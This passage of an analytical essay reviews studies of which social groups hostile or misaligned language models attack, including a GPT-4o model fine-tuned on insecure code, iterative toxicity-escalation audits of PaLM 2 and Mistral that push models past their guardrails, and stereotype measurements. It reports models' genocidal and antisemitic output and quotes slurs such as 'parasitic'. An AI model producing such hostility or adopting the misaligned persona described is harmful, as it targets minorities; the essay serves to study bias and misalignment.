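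Evidence about overall misalignment cannot confirm AE Studio's ranking of groups, because two models can give the same number of hostile answers but direct them at different groups. Replicating the ranking would require asking about each group separately and publishing the rate of hostile answers for each.

### Where the ranking could have come from

The design is strong because the fine-tuning data was code and, according to The Jerusalem Post, contained no hate speech. If the gap is real and the scoring was fair, the model must have learned the difference between groups before fine-tuning.

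The differences between groups could also come from GPT-4o's safety training rather than its pretraining, since safety training may protect some groups better than others. If OpenAI had trained the model more thoroughly to avoid anti-Black statements than antisemitic ones, for example, some of that extra protection might have survived the fine-tuning. AE Studio's comparison with the unmodified GPT-4o cannot rule this out, because that model had received the same safety training. Repeating the test on a base model, which has had no safety training, would help to separate the two possibilities.

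AE Studio believes the result exposed something already in the model. The researchers argue on the project's website, as quoted in *The monster behind the LLM*, that safety training "merely teaches it to wear a mask". Rosenblatt made a similar point to Jewish Review of Books, contrasting surface problems of framing and filters with attitudes he believes lie deep in the system.

Research on personas suggests that the ranking may instead reflect the character a model adopts when trained on bad code, perhaps one resembling the Nazi war criminal in OpenAI's examples. Training on other bad behaviour could favour a character with different hatreds. Graham and colleagues saw something like this when their free-market and classical-music models expressed different prejudices. AE Studio used only one type of training data, so its results cannot distinguish a general ranking in GPT-4o from the preferences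 of one character. They also cannot show whether models from other companies would rank the groups the same way.

### How well the figures fit envious prejudice

The experiment did not measure how much warmth or competence the model associated with each group, or how often each group appears in training text, so the published rates allow only a loose comparison with the theory.

Glick's account of scapegoating would predict the gap between Jews and Black people, provided that the questions steered the model toward crises and blame. The answer about financial crises fits especially well, because the model described people blaming Jews for an economic collapse and attacking them, though nothing in Berg and Rosenblatt's description suggests that the questions mentioned the economy. But this is one answer out of thousands, chosen for a newspaper article, and the model could equally have drawn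 on historical descriptions of pogroms or on conspiracy narratives about Jewish bankers. Extreme violence was also not limited to Jews, since the wish to eradicate a group appeared in answers about white people too.

The results for Muslims and Arabs are harder to explain by envy. Muslims fell into the same middling cluster as Black people in the survey by Fiske and colleagues, but the model was hostile in 7% of its answers about Muslims and less than 5% of those about Black people. Stereotypes of Muslims and Arabs as violent might explain the difference better than stereotypes about their competence. The survey is also more than twenty years old, and Americans may see Muslims differently now. The gap could be as small as two points, which is too small to support a strong conclusion.

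Black people, Christians and Buddhists all had rates under 5%. This is surprising if a misaligned model just repeats the most familiar American prejudices, since the rate for Black people should then be clearly higher than the rate for Christians. The full data may show such a gap, because "under 5%" covers both 4.9% and 0.1%.

The questions may also have revealed one form of prejudice more readily than others. A question about a group's future invites answers about whether the group survives, the most hostile of which is genocide. An answer that places Black people in neglected neighbourhoods would be contemptuous, but a scorer looking for extreme hostility might not count it. The experiment could therefore have found more hostility to Jews partly because it was better at detecting the kind that people direct at them. Questions about whom to hire, house or help would be more likely to reveal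 contempt.

An essay in the Jewish Review of Books offers a historical explanation that doesn't depend on envy. It draws on *Anti-Judaism*, in which the historian David Nirenberg argues that Western thinkers have long used negative ideas about Judaism to define their own beliefs. The essay's example is Saint Paul's contrast between the letter of the law, which kills, and the spirit, which gives life. Later writers turned this into a stereotype of Jews as rigid and unspiritual. A model trained on centuries of such writing could associate Jews with whatever a text rejects, even in passages with no insults or mention of money or power.

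This would help explain why Jews ranked above groups that face more hostility in everyday American life. But it is untested, and it does not explain why Arabs came second among the groups whose rate or rank for hostile content was published. Unlike Glick's explanation, it predicts that hostility to Jews should remain high in answers about religion, law or morality, where there is no disaster to blame on anyone. AE Studio's questions about the future do not separate those subjects.

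## Audits that let a model choose whom to attack

AE Studio's researchers named a group in every question, so their results cannot show whom a hostile model would attack if nobody suggested a target. Ashiqur KhudaBukhsh of the Rochester Institute of Technology helped run three audits that come closer to showing this. In the first, researchers had models make hostile text steadily more hostile and recorded which groups the models added. The second analyzed some of that text as a network of targets. The third measured which groups models associate with hostile statements, without having the models write any.

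The models in all three audits date from 2023 and 2024, and current systems may behave differently. The audits also share data and researchers, so they are not three independent confirmations.

### Making hostile text worse

Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues (2024), in *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole*, first tested PaLM 2, a language model Google released in 2023. They listed 193 nationalities, 1,023 ethnic groups and 50 religions, for a total of 1,266 groups. For each group they wrote one sentence calling its members nice and another calling them not nice. They asked the model to make each sentence more toxic, then gave it its own answer and asked again, until Google's safety filter blocked the exchange or the model repeated itself. They told the model it could bring in other groups but didn't suggest any.

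The long starting list is the audit's main strength. Each group started only 60 of the 75,960 runs, because the researchers tried both sentences at 30 randomness settings. If a group kept turning up in runs that began with other groups, the model must have introduced it. The first rewrite always attacked the starting group, so the model chose its own targets only in later steps.

PaLM 2 produced at least one toxic rewrite in 70,477 runs, and the average run contained about five. Its ten most frequent targets were Jews, women, Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ people, Asian people, immigrants, Chinese people, feminists and liberals. The runs started only from nationalities, ethnic groups and religions, so half of these targets (women, LGBTQ people, immigrants, feminists and liberals) were never starting points.

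KhudaBukhsh (2024), in a summary also called *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole*, writes that the text was especially harsh about Jews, Black people, Muslims, women and LGBTQ people. According to The Week, he later told CNN that Jews were among the three groups that models attack most, even without provocation.

The researchers then used the method on nine openly available models, including Mistral 7B, Vicuna and Alpaca, and all nine produced hateful text. Two others, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, resisted. The eight groups that Mistral attacked most often were Jews, Muslims, Black people, women, LGBTQ people, immigrants, Mexicans and Asian people. All but Mexicans were also among PaLM 2's top ten. Google and Mistral each have their own training methods, so this overlap suggests the choice of targets comes from something the models share, most likely the kind of text they learned from. The other models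 add less support because several of them, including Vicuna and Alpaca, are fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA, so their results are not independent.

Google's filter may have distorted the counts. It blocked 23.8% of first requests about religious groups, compared with 10.75% for nationalities and 5.41% for ethnic groups. Runs that started with a religion therefore averaged only 3.5 steps, compared with 5.2 for ethnic groups. Blocked attacks are missing from the record, so if the filter blocked text about Jews and Muslims more readily, the counts may understate how likely PaLM 2 was to attack them.

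The number of runs also makes the evidence look more extensive than it is, because five of the 30 settings removed all randomness and so should have produced nearly identical text from the same sentence.

Dutta and colleagues checked whether their wording had caused the results. They paraphrased the instruction and, in another test, gave the model only a group's name with no opening sentence. The output remained similar in character. When they left out the permission to add groups, the model still added some, but fewer. They don't say how many fewer, so it is unclear how much of the pattern depends on that permission.

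### Whether the targets are envied or despised

Neither envy nor contempt explains PaLM 2's list of targets. Jews and Asian people belong to the envied cluster in the surveys by Fiske and colleagues, and so do feminists, according to a review in *Self-Stigma Among People With Mental Health Problems*. But Black people and Muslims, who are also on the list, fell in the middle on both warmth and competence. Rich people, whom participants envied at least as clearly as Jews, are not in the top ten. Neither are homeless people and welfare recipients, who scored lowest on warmth and should have been the main targets if low warmth alone drew attacks.

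The instructions may explain some of these absences. The researchers invited the model to add "target groups" or, in some reruns, "identity groups", and people seldom use either term for the rich or the homeless. The instructions also asked for more toxic text. Most readers would find an attack on a persecuted minority more toxic than an attack on bankers, so following the instructions could lead a model to choose the minority.

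The list looks more like a far-right extremist's list of enemies. It includes feminists and liberals, as Koch and colleagues' findings on progressive beliefs would suggest. Some of PaLM 2's output called for a world safe for white people, and PaLM 2 also used the Nazi term for people considered subhuman. None of the other models the researchers checked used the word in their hostile text, although Mistral, Tulu and Alpaca could use it correctly in a sentence when asked. PaLM 2's use of the term recalls the Nazi war criminal among OpenAI's examples of the toxic persona.

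However, PaLM 2 didn't always write like a far-right extremist. In extra runs that started with Republicans, it called them racist and homophobic, which are accusations from the left. In runs that started with Democrats, it accused them of hating white people and Christians. It also attacked vegans and climate activists. The model seems able to imitate whichever kind of speaker would attack a given group. Far-right language may dominate when the model picks its own targets because far-right text attacks so many groups at once.

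The stereotype content model is better at predicting the accusations against each group. The researchers trained a word embedding on the hostile text, so that words used in similar contexts were placed close together. The words nearest to "Jews" included "greedy", "conniving" and "parasitic", and those nearest to "Muslims" included "terrorists". Those nearest to "disabled" included "burden" and words for killing people deemed unfit to live. By contrast, the words nearest to "Hindus" and "Sikhs" were mostly the names of other religious groups.

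The first rewrites about nationalities also differed by continent. Words such as "stupid", "lazy" and "drain" were more common for African countries than for the rest of the world, while "arrogant" and "stuck-up" were more common for European ones. This roughly matches the distinction between groups seen as incompetent and groups seen as competent but cold. The pattern is especially useful evidence because every country received the same opening sentences. Asian countries don't fit as well, since the rewrites about them included "backwards" and "terrorists". But Asia includes the Middle East, and "Asian people" in an American survey probably brings to mind a narrower group.

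The accusations against women and feminists differ in a similar way. In the examples Dutta and colleagues print, PaLM 2 called women irrational and fit only for housework, but described feminists as a hate group that wants to destroy men and the family. The theory predicts this kind of contrast between a low-status group and a more powerful subgroup.

The separation isn't complete, though, because PaLM 2 described Jews as vermin and filth as well as schemers, combining disgust with fear of their supposed power. The researchers also printed only a selection of examples and didn't count how often each accusation occurred.

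### Obedient and misaligned hostility

PaLM 2's attacks were obedient, meaning that a user asked for hostility and the model complied. Hostility is misaligned when a model becomes hostile without being asked. Google didn't intend its model to write such text, so the attacks were a failure of safety training, but a much narrower one than emergent misalignment. The control model that Betley and colleagues trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly malicious.

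A small check by Dutta and colleagues also suggests that PaLM 2 was carrying out a task. They sampled 300 outputs containing words for killing, such as "exterminated". The model added a disclaimer or criticism in 15.3% of them, such as a reminder that stereotypes are harmful, and attributed the hateful views to someone else in another 4.3%. A model that wished harm on these groups would have little reason to add such comments. The other 80.3% had no disclaimer, but that is weak evidence of malice because the user had asked for toxic text and a disclaimer makes it less toxic.

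KhudaBukhsh draws the stronger conclusion that the audit gets past a model's guardrails and exposes biases the model learned from its training text. He compares what a model can generate to the thoughts that cross a person's mind, and its guardrails to the filter that stops the person from saying them aloud. He argues that PaLM 2's training text must have included something similar to the model's horrific output.

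He is probably right about the training text, but knowing what bigots write is different from being disposed to attack the same people. A novelist writing a speech for a fascist character will make the character attack Jews because the novelist knows that fascists do, whatever the novelist's own opinions. PaLM 2's choice of targets could likewise reflect what it had learned about hate speech.

A model's choice of target could still help predict what a misaligned model would do. If Marks and colleagues are right that models draw on simulated characters, a request for hateful text and fine-tuning on insecure code might both lead a model to speak like the same sort of extremist, in which case the targets should be similar. They could differ if fine-tuning brings out a different character.

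Jews were among the main targets in both the escalation audit and AE Studio's experiment. Black people were also among PaLM 2's and Mistral's most frequent targets in the audit, but AE Studio's model made hateful statements in less than 5% of its answers about them. The audit's result is compatible with the fivefold gap, since a group can be near the top of a list and still receive far fewer attacks than the group above it. The two studies also used different models and measures. But the audit provides no evidence that models generally spare Black people when they choose their own targets.

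### A network of targets

Dutta and colleagues released more than 1.3 million responses from the ten models when they presented the escalation audit at the IJCAI conference in 2024. *Navigating the Rabbit Hole* (Magu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) used the 190,599 responses from Mistral 7B to study attacks on people with mental illness. No run had started with a group defined by mental illness, so Mistral itself introduced every attack on one.

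Magu and colleagues used another language model, Llama 3.2, to extract the targets from each output. It was supposed to leave out groups that the text only mentioned. For example, a passage accusing New Zealanders of hating gay people attacks only New Zealanders. The researchers then built a network in which each target is a point. Whenever one output attacked Muslims and the next output in the same run attacked immigrants, they added a link from Muslims to immigrants or strengthened the existing one. The finished network had 24,184 targets, of which 195 were mental-health groups, such as people with bipolar disorder.

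They compared how central the two kinds of target were, using several standard measures. The table gives the averages for four of them.

| Measure | What it captures | Mental-health groups | All other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | how easy a group is to reach from other groups | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| PageRank | how often someone following links at random would arrive at the group | 0.000083 | 0.000041 |
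| Weighted degree | total strength of the group's links | 952 | 371 |
| Betweenness | how often the group lies on the shortest path between two others | 0.00001 | 0.00007 |

Closeness reflects how many links away a group is from the others in the network. These figures suggest the scaled form, which is 1 divided by the average distance, so 0.71 corresponds to about 1.4 links and 0.63 to about 1.6. PageRank, devised by Google's founders to rank web pages, also takes into account how well connected a group's neighbours are. An imaginary walker follows links at random and occasionally jumps to a new place, and a group's PageRank is the share of visits it receives. Mental-health groups received about twice as many visits each as other groups.

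The differences in the first three measures were statistically significant, but the difference in betweenness was not. Magu and colleagues conclude that Mistral's attacks often reach mental-health groups and then stay on them, rather than passing through them from one kind of target to another.

Mental-health groups do have higher closeness than other groups, but the gap is modest. If we picked one group of each kind at random, the mental-health group would have the higher closeness about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

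The comparison with all other groups is also a weak test. The 2,500 most common labels accounted for 92.4% of all mentions of a target, so most of the remaining labels appeared very rarely. A group can easily score above the average and still be far below Jews or women. Together, the mental-health groups made up 0.8% of the targets and had 2% of the total link strength, which is more than their share but still a small part of the total. However, the study's design also made a difference harder to find, because many of the other groups were guaranteed to appear as starting points and the attacks on mentally ill people were spread over 195 labels.

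Mistral's tendency to write lists may have inflated the result. The network links every target in one output to every target in the next. If Mistral listed 20 disorders and then repeated the list, those two outputs would add 400 to the total link strength, while two successive attacks on a single group would add only 1. Lists of disorders seem to have been common. Of the 195 mental-health groups, 116 fell into one cluster of closely connected targets, mostly specific diagnoses such as panic disorder and dyslexia. Another 32 fell into a second cluster of general terms such as "mental illness". These groups may therefore have scored high partly because psychiatry has many diagnoses for a model to list.

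### What attacks on mentally ill people mean for envy

*Self-Stigma Among People With Mental Health Problems* places people with mental illness among the despised groups, alongside homeless people. Research on specific conditions has found more varied attitudes. Earlier research on stigma had often treated mental illness as a single category, so Sadler, Meagor and Kaye (2012) surveyed Americans online about individual illnesses in *Stereotypes of mental disorders differ in competence and warmth*.

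A later review, *The different faces of mental illness stigma*, compares the few studies of this kind. They consistently found that people see those with psychotic illnesses such as schizophrenia as cold and incompetent. People with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease are seen as equally incompetent but warmer, which should lead to pity. The studies disagree about people with anxiety or depression. Sadler and colleagues found that they were seen as warm but incompetent, while other studies placed them in the despised group and one placed them in the envied group.

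A simple envy account, in which models target groups they associate with competence and bad intentions, doesn't easily explain why Mistral brought up people with schizophrenia. Its mentions of people with dyslexia are even harder to explain this way. Glick's theory of scapegoating has the same problem. The BIAS map better explains the attacks on people with schizophrenia, because it predicts active harm to any group that seems cold. But it predicts that pitied groups will be neglected rather than attacked, so it can't explain calls to kill people with learning disorders.

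Envy could still explain some of the hostility, but the results rule it out as a general rule for how a model picks its targets. Models may attack Jews as dangerous rivals and mentally ill people as a burden. In the examples that Magu and colleagues print, Mistral repeatedly described people with mental disorders as a burden on society or a waste of space, which supports this. A far-right character would also produce both kinds of attack, since the Nazis murdered disabled people as well as Jews.

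Magu and colleagues also argue that Mistral stigmatised mentally ill people more severely than the groups it started with. They compared the first output of each run with the first output that attacked a mental-health group, and used Llama 3.2 to check the text about each target for four elements of stigma. The share of targets facing loss of status or discrimination was 70 percentage points higher in the later output. But they had asked for more toxic text at every step, so later outputs should be harsher whoever the target is. A fairer test would compare attacks on mental-health groups with attacks on other newly added groups at the same step.

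### Measuring associations without hostile text

The third audit avoids the problem of obedience, because the models didn't have to write anything hateful. *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be a Closet Antisemite?* (Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AAAI conference, examined five openly available models: Mistral 7B, Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Gemma 2. When simply asked to fill in the missing group in hostile sentences, Mistral complied, but Llama 3 repeated the question and Gemma 2 returned nothing. Such refusals hide whatever associations a model has learned.

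The researchers therefore used the model's internal probabilities. They took 1,000 hostile statements, blanked out the group in each, and calculated in four steps how strongly the remaining words pointed to each candidate group.

1. *Measure the effect of each word.* The researchers hide and reveal the descriptive words in a statement and record how the model's score for a group changes. A word's effect can depend on which other words are visible, so they average it over the possible combinations. The result is the word's Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players who produced it.
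2. *Turn the effects into shares.* They average the Shapley values of all the descriptive words to get one number, a(g), for each group g. The attribution score is exp(a(g)) divided by the sum of exp(a) over all the groups, so the scores for one statement add up to 1.
3. *Average over the statements.* This gives each group an aggregate bias score, B(g).
4. *Compare the result with an even split.* An unbiased model would give each of n groups a share of 1/n. The KL bias score measures the distance from that, as the sum over all groups of B(g) × ln(n × B(g)).

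To illustrate the first step, suppose a statement has two descriptive words, and the model's score for a group is 0.10 with both hidden, 0.20 with only the first visible, 0.14 with only the second visible, and 0.30 with both visible. The first word adds 0.10 on its own and 0.16 when the second is already visible, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.13. The second adds 0.04 on its own and 0.10 when the first is already visible, so its Shapley value is 0.07. The two values add up to 0.20, the full effect of revealing both words.

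The KL bias score is 0 when all groups have equal shares and reaches its maximum, ln(n), when one of the n groups has the whole share. With ten groups, the maximum is about 2.30. Suppose one group has a share of 0.19 and the other nine have 0.09 each. The first group contributes 0.19 × ln(1.9), or about 0.122, and the others together contribute 0.81 × ln(0.9), or about −0.085, for a total of about 0.037. A group can therefore have more than twice the share of any other while the score stays close to zero.

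Such a score looks too small when compared with the theoretical maximum. Dutta and colleagues report that Shapley values in their method lie between 0 and 1. If so, the second step can't make one group's share more than about 2.7 times another's. With ten groups, no share could then exceed 0.23, and the KL bias score couldn't exceed about 0.12. A score of 0.037 would be almost a third of that limit.

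In a smaller test with 100 statements and ten groups, Jews were among the three groups with the highest aggregate bias scores in four of the five models. If the rankings were random, a given group would be in the top three of at least four models only about 3% of the time. But that figure assumes that the models' rankings are independent, and Llama 2 and Llama 3 ranked the groups in a very similar order.

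The other 900 statements came from Social Bias Frames, a collection of stereotypes that contains far more about some groups than others. The researchers took 50 statements about each of 18 groups and used all 900 with 20 groups. The five models ranked in the same order on both sets of statements, with Llama 3 the least biased, so the method ranks models consistently by overall bias. This doesn't confirm the ranking of groups, because a model's overall score can stay the same while its bias shifts from one group to another.

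The models also differed in their bias against groups other than Jews. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 showed considerable bias against Muslims, while the first version of Gemma scored much lower than Llama 2. Across all ten groups, the rankings of Llama 2 and Gemma were negatively correlated. If models simply absorbed one widely shared pattern of prejudice, whether envious or contemptuous, their rankings should be more alike.

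The choice of groups and statements limits what the smaller test can add to the escalation audit. Eight of its ten groups were the ones Mistral had attacked most often, and the researchers added men and white people for contrast. The ranking shows how Jews compare with other frequent targets, but not whether models would link the statements even more strongly to a group outside the list, such as rich people or people with schizophrenia. The researchers picked the 100 statements by hand from the hostile text of the first audit. Each group had ten, but some of the wording may have suited particular groups.

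A high attribution score can also reflect knowledge instead of hostility. To show that their method works, Dutta and colleagues tested Llama 3 with the word "Holocaust" and found that the model linked it to Jews more than to any other group. They treat this as the correct answer to a factual question. When they asked Mistral which group should be put in concentration camps, it also answered "Jews", which they treat as evidence of bias. Both answers could come from the same knowledge of history. A model trained on texts about antisemitism will connect accusations of greed or world control with Jews even if those texts condemned the accusations. The attribution score does not distinguish such a model from one that would make the accusations itself.

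## Whether language models have learned the warmth and competence stereotypes

The envy explanation works only if language models have learned which groups people see as competent but cold. The accusations in PaLM 2's hostile text suggested that PaLM 2 had learned this, but the researchers had asked it for toxic text. Other studies that measured stereotypes in ordinary models without asking for hostility found much of the human pattern, but they provide less evidence about Jews and Black people than is needed to support the envy explanation.

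### Comparing 98 groups

The obvious test is to have a model rate each group for warmth and competence, as Fiske and colleagues had people do, but the ratings tend to bunch together. *SCoUT*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper by Wu, Li and Xue, found that this method gave more than a third of groups exactly the same warmth score.

They therefore asked models which of two groups was warmer or which was more competent, using 98 groups from the surveys by Fiske, Cuddy and their colleagues. They repeated each question and put the groups in both orders, then turned the answers into scores with a method that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927.

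Thurstone's method assumes that each group has a hidden score, u, and that judgements of the group vary around that score by a typical amount, σ. The probability that a model ranks group A above group B is then

P(A above B) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. If two groups have the same score, the probability is 50%. Suppose A scores 1 and B scores 0. If σ is 1 for both groups, the model should choose A about 76% of the time. If σ is 0.5 for both, meaning the model's judgements vary less, it should choose A about 92% of the time. The researchers looked for the scores and spreads that best fitted the model's actual choices.

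For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the scores correctly predicted about 95% of the comparisons that were not used to fit them. For the smallest DeepSeek model, they correctly predicted only 75% for competence and 69% for warmth, though both figures rose above 84% when the prompt told the model to reason first. Random or circular answers (A above B, B above C and C above A) would have been much harder to predict, so the larger models rank the groups in a consistent order.

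Different models also rank social groups in nearly the same order. Wu and colleagues compared five models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using prompts that asked for reasoning. The average rank correlation between models was 0.92 for warmth and 0.97 for competence, where 1 means an identical order.

Models that agree with each other may still disagree with people. To compare the results with the theory, Wu and colleagues sorted the groups into four clusters by their scores in Llama 3.3, then had the model rate how much admiration, pity, envy and contempt each group arouses. The model rated each emotion highest for the cluster where the theory predicts it.

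| Cluster | Examples | Matching emotion | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm, competent | doctors, teachers | admiration | 3.58 |
| warm, incompetent | housekeepers, southerners | pity | 3.26 |
| cold, competent | CEOs, lawyers | envy | 2.52 |
| cold, incompetent | criminals, goths | contempt | 2.62 |

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The clustering method always produces as many clusters as the researcher requests, so finding four is no evidence that the groups fall naturally into four types. The ratings for envy and contempt, the two emotions that matter most for explaining hostility, were also lower than those for admiration and pity and varied more within each cluster. Llama's pretraining text probably includes psychology papers about the stereotype content model, so Llama could partly be repeating the theory.

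Wu and colleagues don't discuss where Jews or Black people fell, although the surveys behind their list covered both. Their study supports the general claim that models have learned warmth and competence stereotypes, but it gives no direct evidence about the two groups in the fivefold gap.

Newer models also produce mixed stereotypes. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rate people from 34 regions. In every model, regions that scored higher on warmth tended to score lower on competence. The correlations ranged from −0.56 for Gemini to −0.16 for GPT-5.4, and all but GPT-5.4's were statistically significant. A model that simply rated some regions more favorably overall would have shown a positive correlation.

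### Warmth and competence inside a model

A model might produce consistent rankings without using warmth and competence when it writes about people. Wu and colleagues therefore examined Llama 3.3's attention heads, small components that pass information between the words of a text. They gave the model a neutral prompt about each group and recorded the output of every head. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in a head's output, to predict the group's warmth or competence score.

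Predictions from the best attention head for warmth had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the warmth scores, and the figure for competence was 0.90. Most of the successful heads were in the upper-middle layers. The model has thousands of heads and there were only 98 groups, so the best head would score well partly by luck. But the probes also worked on prompts they hadn't been fitted to. When a prompt described a person with a single word, such as an adjective, the probes gave higher scores to words that human raters had judged warm or competent.

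In this second test, the warmth gap between high-rated and low-rated words (0.081) was almost as large as the gap between high-scoring and low-scoring groups (0.087). The competence gap was much smaller for words (0.038) than for groups (0.125). Wu and colleagues suggest that training text often mentions a group's status together with its abilities, so the model learns competence as part of the group's identity, while warmth depends more on the words a writer uses to describe someone.

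If the researchers are right, a hostile context could make a group seem colder without making it seem less competent. Glick's account of scapegoating requires that a group be seen as both cold and competent, but the researchers didn't test the probes on hostile text.

They tested whether the heads affect what the model writes by steering the warmth heads along the direction the probes had found. The model described a CEO who met a stranger with caution when steered toward coldness, and one who was friendly and offered help when steered toward warmth.

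In a larger test, the model wrote reviews of professors of different races and genders, and a classifier scored how communal, or roughly how warm, the language was. The average score was 57.5 without steering, 40.4 with steering toward coldness and 86.7 with steering toward warmth. The one exception was Hispanic men, whose score rose slightly with steering toward coldness.

The warmth heads therefore influence how the model portrays people. For competence, Wu and colleagues give only an example, in which an intern's talk became more or less confident. They also measured friendliness of tone rather than hostility, so it is still untested whether steering a group toward coldness would make a misaligned model attack it.

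### Jewish names and the competent but cold profile

The biography study that The Jerusalem Post described does test how a model portrays Jews. Gal Gutman of Ben-Gurion University and Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University published it in *American Psychologist* in 2026 as "From Myth to Model". According to Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026), ChatGPT-4 Turbo first had to infer a location, job, values, three good traits and three bad traits for the person behind each of the 252 names. It then wrote a life story of about 100 words for each.

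After removing the names and all references to religion, the researchers had ChatGPT, DeepSeek and 378 people rate the characters on dozens of traits. According to The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*, the characters that originally had Jewish names were rated more intelligent, confident, assertive and efficient than the others, but less friendly, warm and likable. They were also rated more privileged, dominant and oppressive. The human raters found the same pattern, so AI scoring alone doesn't explain it. Gutman and Gilead repeated the study with DeepSeek and Mistral and got similar results.

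This is the profile that Fiske and colleagues found for Jews, and the model produced it though no one had asked it for stereotypes. However, neither the university nor the newspaper gives the size of the differences, so the Jewish characters could have been slightly or much colder than the others.

Some of the coldness may also come from the jobs the model assigned. In the university's two printed examples, both men are 52, but Zachary Oppenheimer is an ambitious financial analyst and Curtis Stewart "brings history to life with remarkable enthusiasm". Readers might find a financial analyst colder than a history enthusiast whatever his background. The model assigned the job based on the name, so this is still a stereotype, but it may be mainly about what Jews do for a living.

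The comparison also leaves out Black people, the group that matters most for the fivefold gap. Gutman and Gilead compared Jewish names with non-Jewish ones such as Tyler Johnson and Dylan Wilson, but not with names that suggest a Black or Asian American. Their study shows that a model portrays Jews as competent but cold. Gutman expects the same method to reveal troubling portraits of other groups, but until someone tries it, we won't know whether the model portrays Black people as warmer.

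A more basic objection is that the profile is flattering rather than hostile. Many people would be glad to be called intelligent, efficient and good at leading others. When the researchers asked AI models which famous characters fitted the profile, the answers included heroes such as Sherlock Holmes and Tony Stark.

Gutman and Gilead reply that traits that are harmless or admirable separately can still combine into an old prejudice. The list of characters also included Walter White, the drug lord of *Breaking Bad*, and Michael Corleone of *The Godfather*. The researchers see both as master manipulators who resemble the "puppet master" of antisemitic propaganda. When they asked three AI models which social groups people associate with these characters' traits, all three named Jews.

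The last step is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers had told the models that the study was about prejudice, which invites a model to name a well-known stereotype. The general reply is sound, though, and Fiske and colleagues made a similar point about praise for Jewish cleverness. The reply shows that the profile resembles an antisemitic caricature, but not that a model with this profile would treat Jews badly. Gilead says only that models "may be predisposed" to judge them in a prejudiced way.

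The puppet master is also a figure in conspiracy theories. A model could have learned the profile just as easily from stories about secret Jewish power as from ordinary resentment of success, so the biographies are no better evidence for envy than for the influence of conspiracy theories.

### Wealth and status in stories

A much larger study, *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), shows how common the association between Jews and wealth is among models. In it, 23 recent models wrote roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as a high income, and left the model to invent the rest. Other AI models then extracted the character's age, religion, job and other attributes from each story.

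The researchers looked for attributes that appeared together unusually often. Their measure, called lift, is the share of characters with an attribute in one set of stories divided by the share in all the stories. If 2% of all characters were Jewish but 7% of rich characters were, the lift would be 3.5. They counted an association only if it was statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2.

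Ten of the 23 models made rich characters Jewish disproportionately often, with a lift of 3.5. Twelve did the same for characters who worked in business, finance or law, with a lift of 8.8. Six models made poor characters immigrants disproportionately often. Muslim characters tended to be immigrants in all ten languages and to have insecure jobs in nine.

People tend to see high-status groups as competent, so these stories support the map's placement of groups by competence, with Jews near the top and immigrants and Muslims lower down. They are also further evidence against envy as an explanation for AE Studio's results for Muslims.

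Le Jeune and colleagues didn't measure warmth, so the stories provide little evidence about whether models have learned warmth stereotypes. Their 19 attributes also didn't include race. The closest category to Black Americans was sub-Saharan African origin, which only three models linked disproportionately to low income. Some associations could reflect real differences between groups. The researchers accept this, but argue that models can still reinforce a stereotype by constantly repeating a true pattern.

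Many of the same associations appeared in models from different companies. A quarter of those that human raters judged harmful appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues think the likely causes are shared pretraining data and similar methods of training assistants. The similar rankings that Wu and colleagues found also suggest a common source.

Language made more difference. When the researchers analysed each language separately, about half of a model's harmful associations were confined to one or two languages. The link between high income and Jewish characters was significant in four of the ten. A label could also suggest different people depending on the language. Models often gave Christian characters little education, and the researchers suggest that in English "Christian" may evoke a working-class immigrant from Latin America. Fiske and colleagues had found something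 similar when they separated Black professionals from poor Black people. Because a model's stereotype of a group can vary, AE Studio's ranking might change if someone repeated the experiment in Arabic or Hindi.

The study also offers some support for the idea that safety training protects groups unevenly. Le Jeune and colleagues had 247 people and all 23 models judge how harmful each association was. The models underrated harm in associations involving religion, immigration and income, but overrated it for gender. The researchers suggest that developers have focused on gender bias. If so, training may protect Jews, Muslims and immigrants less than it protects women, although the study can't show how well it protects Black people.

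### Stereotypes beyond warmth and competence

Koch and colleagues objected that the original questionnaires offered little besides warmth and competence, and the same objection applies to studies that ask a model to rate groups on those two dimensions. Nicolas and Caliskan avoided this problem by using open-ended prompts in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (2024). They asked ChatGPT 3.5, Mixtral and Llama 3 to list 50 characteristics that most Americans would associate with a group. The study covered 87 groups, referred to by 1,366 different terms.

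The researchers sorted the answers into 14 dimensions using word lists from earlier research. Warmth and competence were the most common, but they accounted for only about 54% of the answers from ChatGPT and Mixtral and 63% of those from Llama 3. The other dimensions included political and religious beliefs, wealth, appearance, emotions and health. All 14 covered between 88% and 94% of the answers. Models mentioned each dimension about as often as people do, with correlations above 0.93.

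Warmth and competence emerge in language models' associations even when nobody suggests them, which weakens Koch's objection as it applies to these models. But the two dimensions leave out more than a third of what models associate with groups, and some of the missing content could affect whom they attack. Stereotypes about health, for example, might help explain Mistral's attacks on people with mental illness.

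Answers about what most Americans think could also reflect only a model's knowledge of public opinion. Nicolas and Caliskan partly addressed this in an updated version, *What Are Chatbots’ Stereotypes About?* (2025), which added ChatGPT 4.5. They found very similar dimensions when they asked for the model's own views instead of society's. The lists also predicted how models portrayed the same groups in stories. So the stereotypes influence a model's writing even when the question isn't about public opinion, as the biographies of Jewish characters also suggest.

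Nicolas and Caliskan tested the base model of Llama 3, without assistant training, so its results are the most relevant to misalignment. On a positivity scale from −1 to 1, its answers averaged −0.03, while those of ChatGPT and Mixtral averaged 0.19 and 0.26. The difference was especially clear for warmth. Llama 3 tended to describe groups as unfriendly and immoral (about −0.14 for each), but as able (0.23) and assertive (0.44). The two chatbots described groups positively on all four traits.

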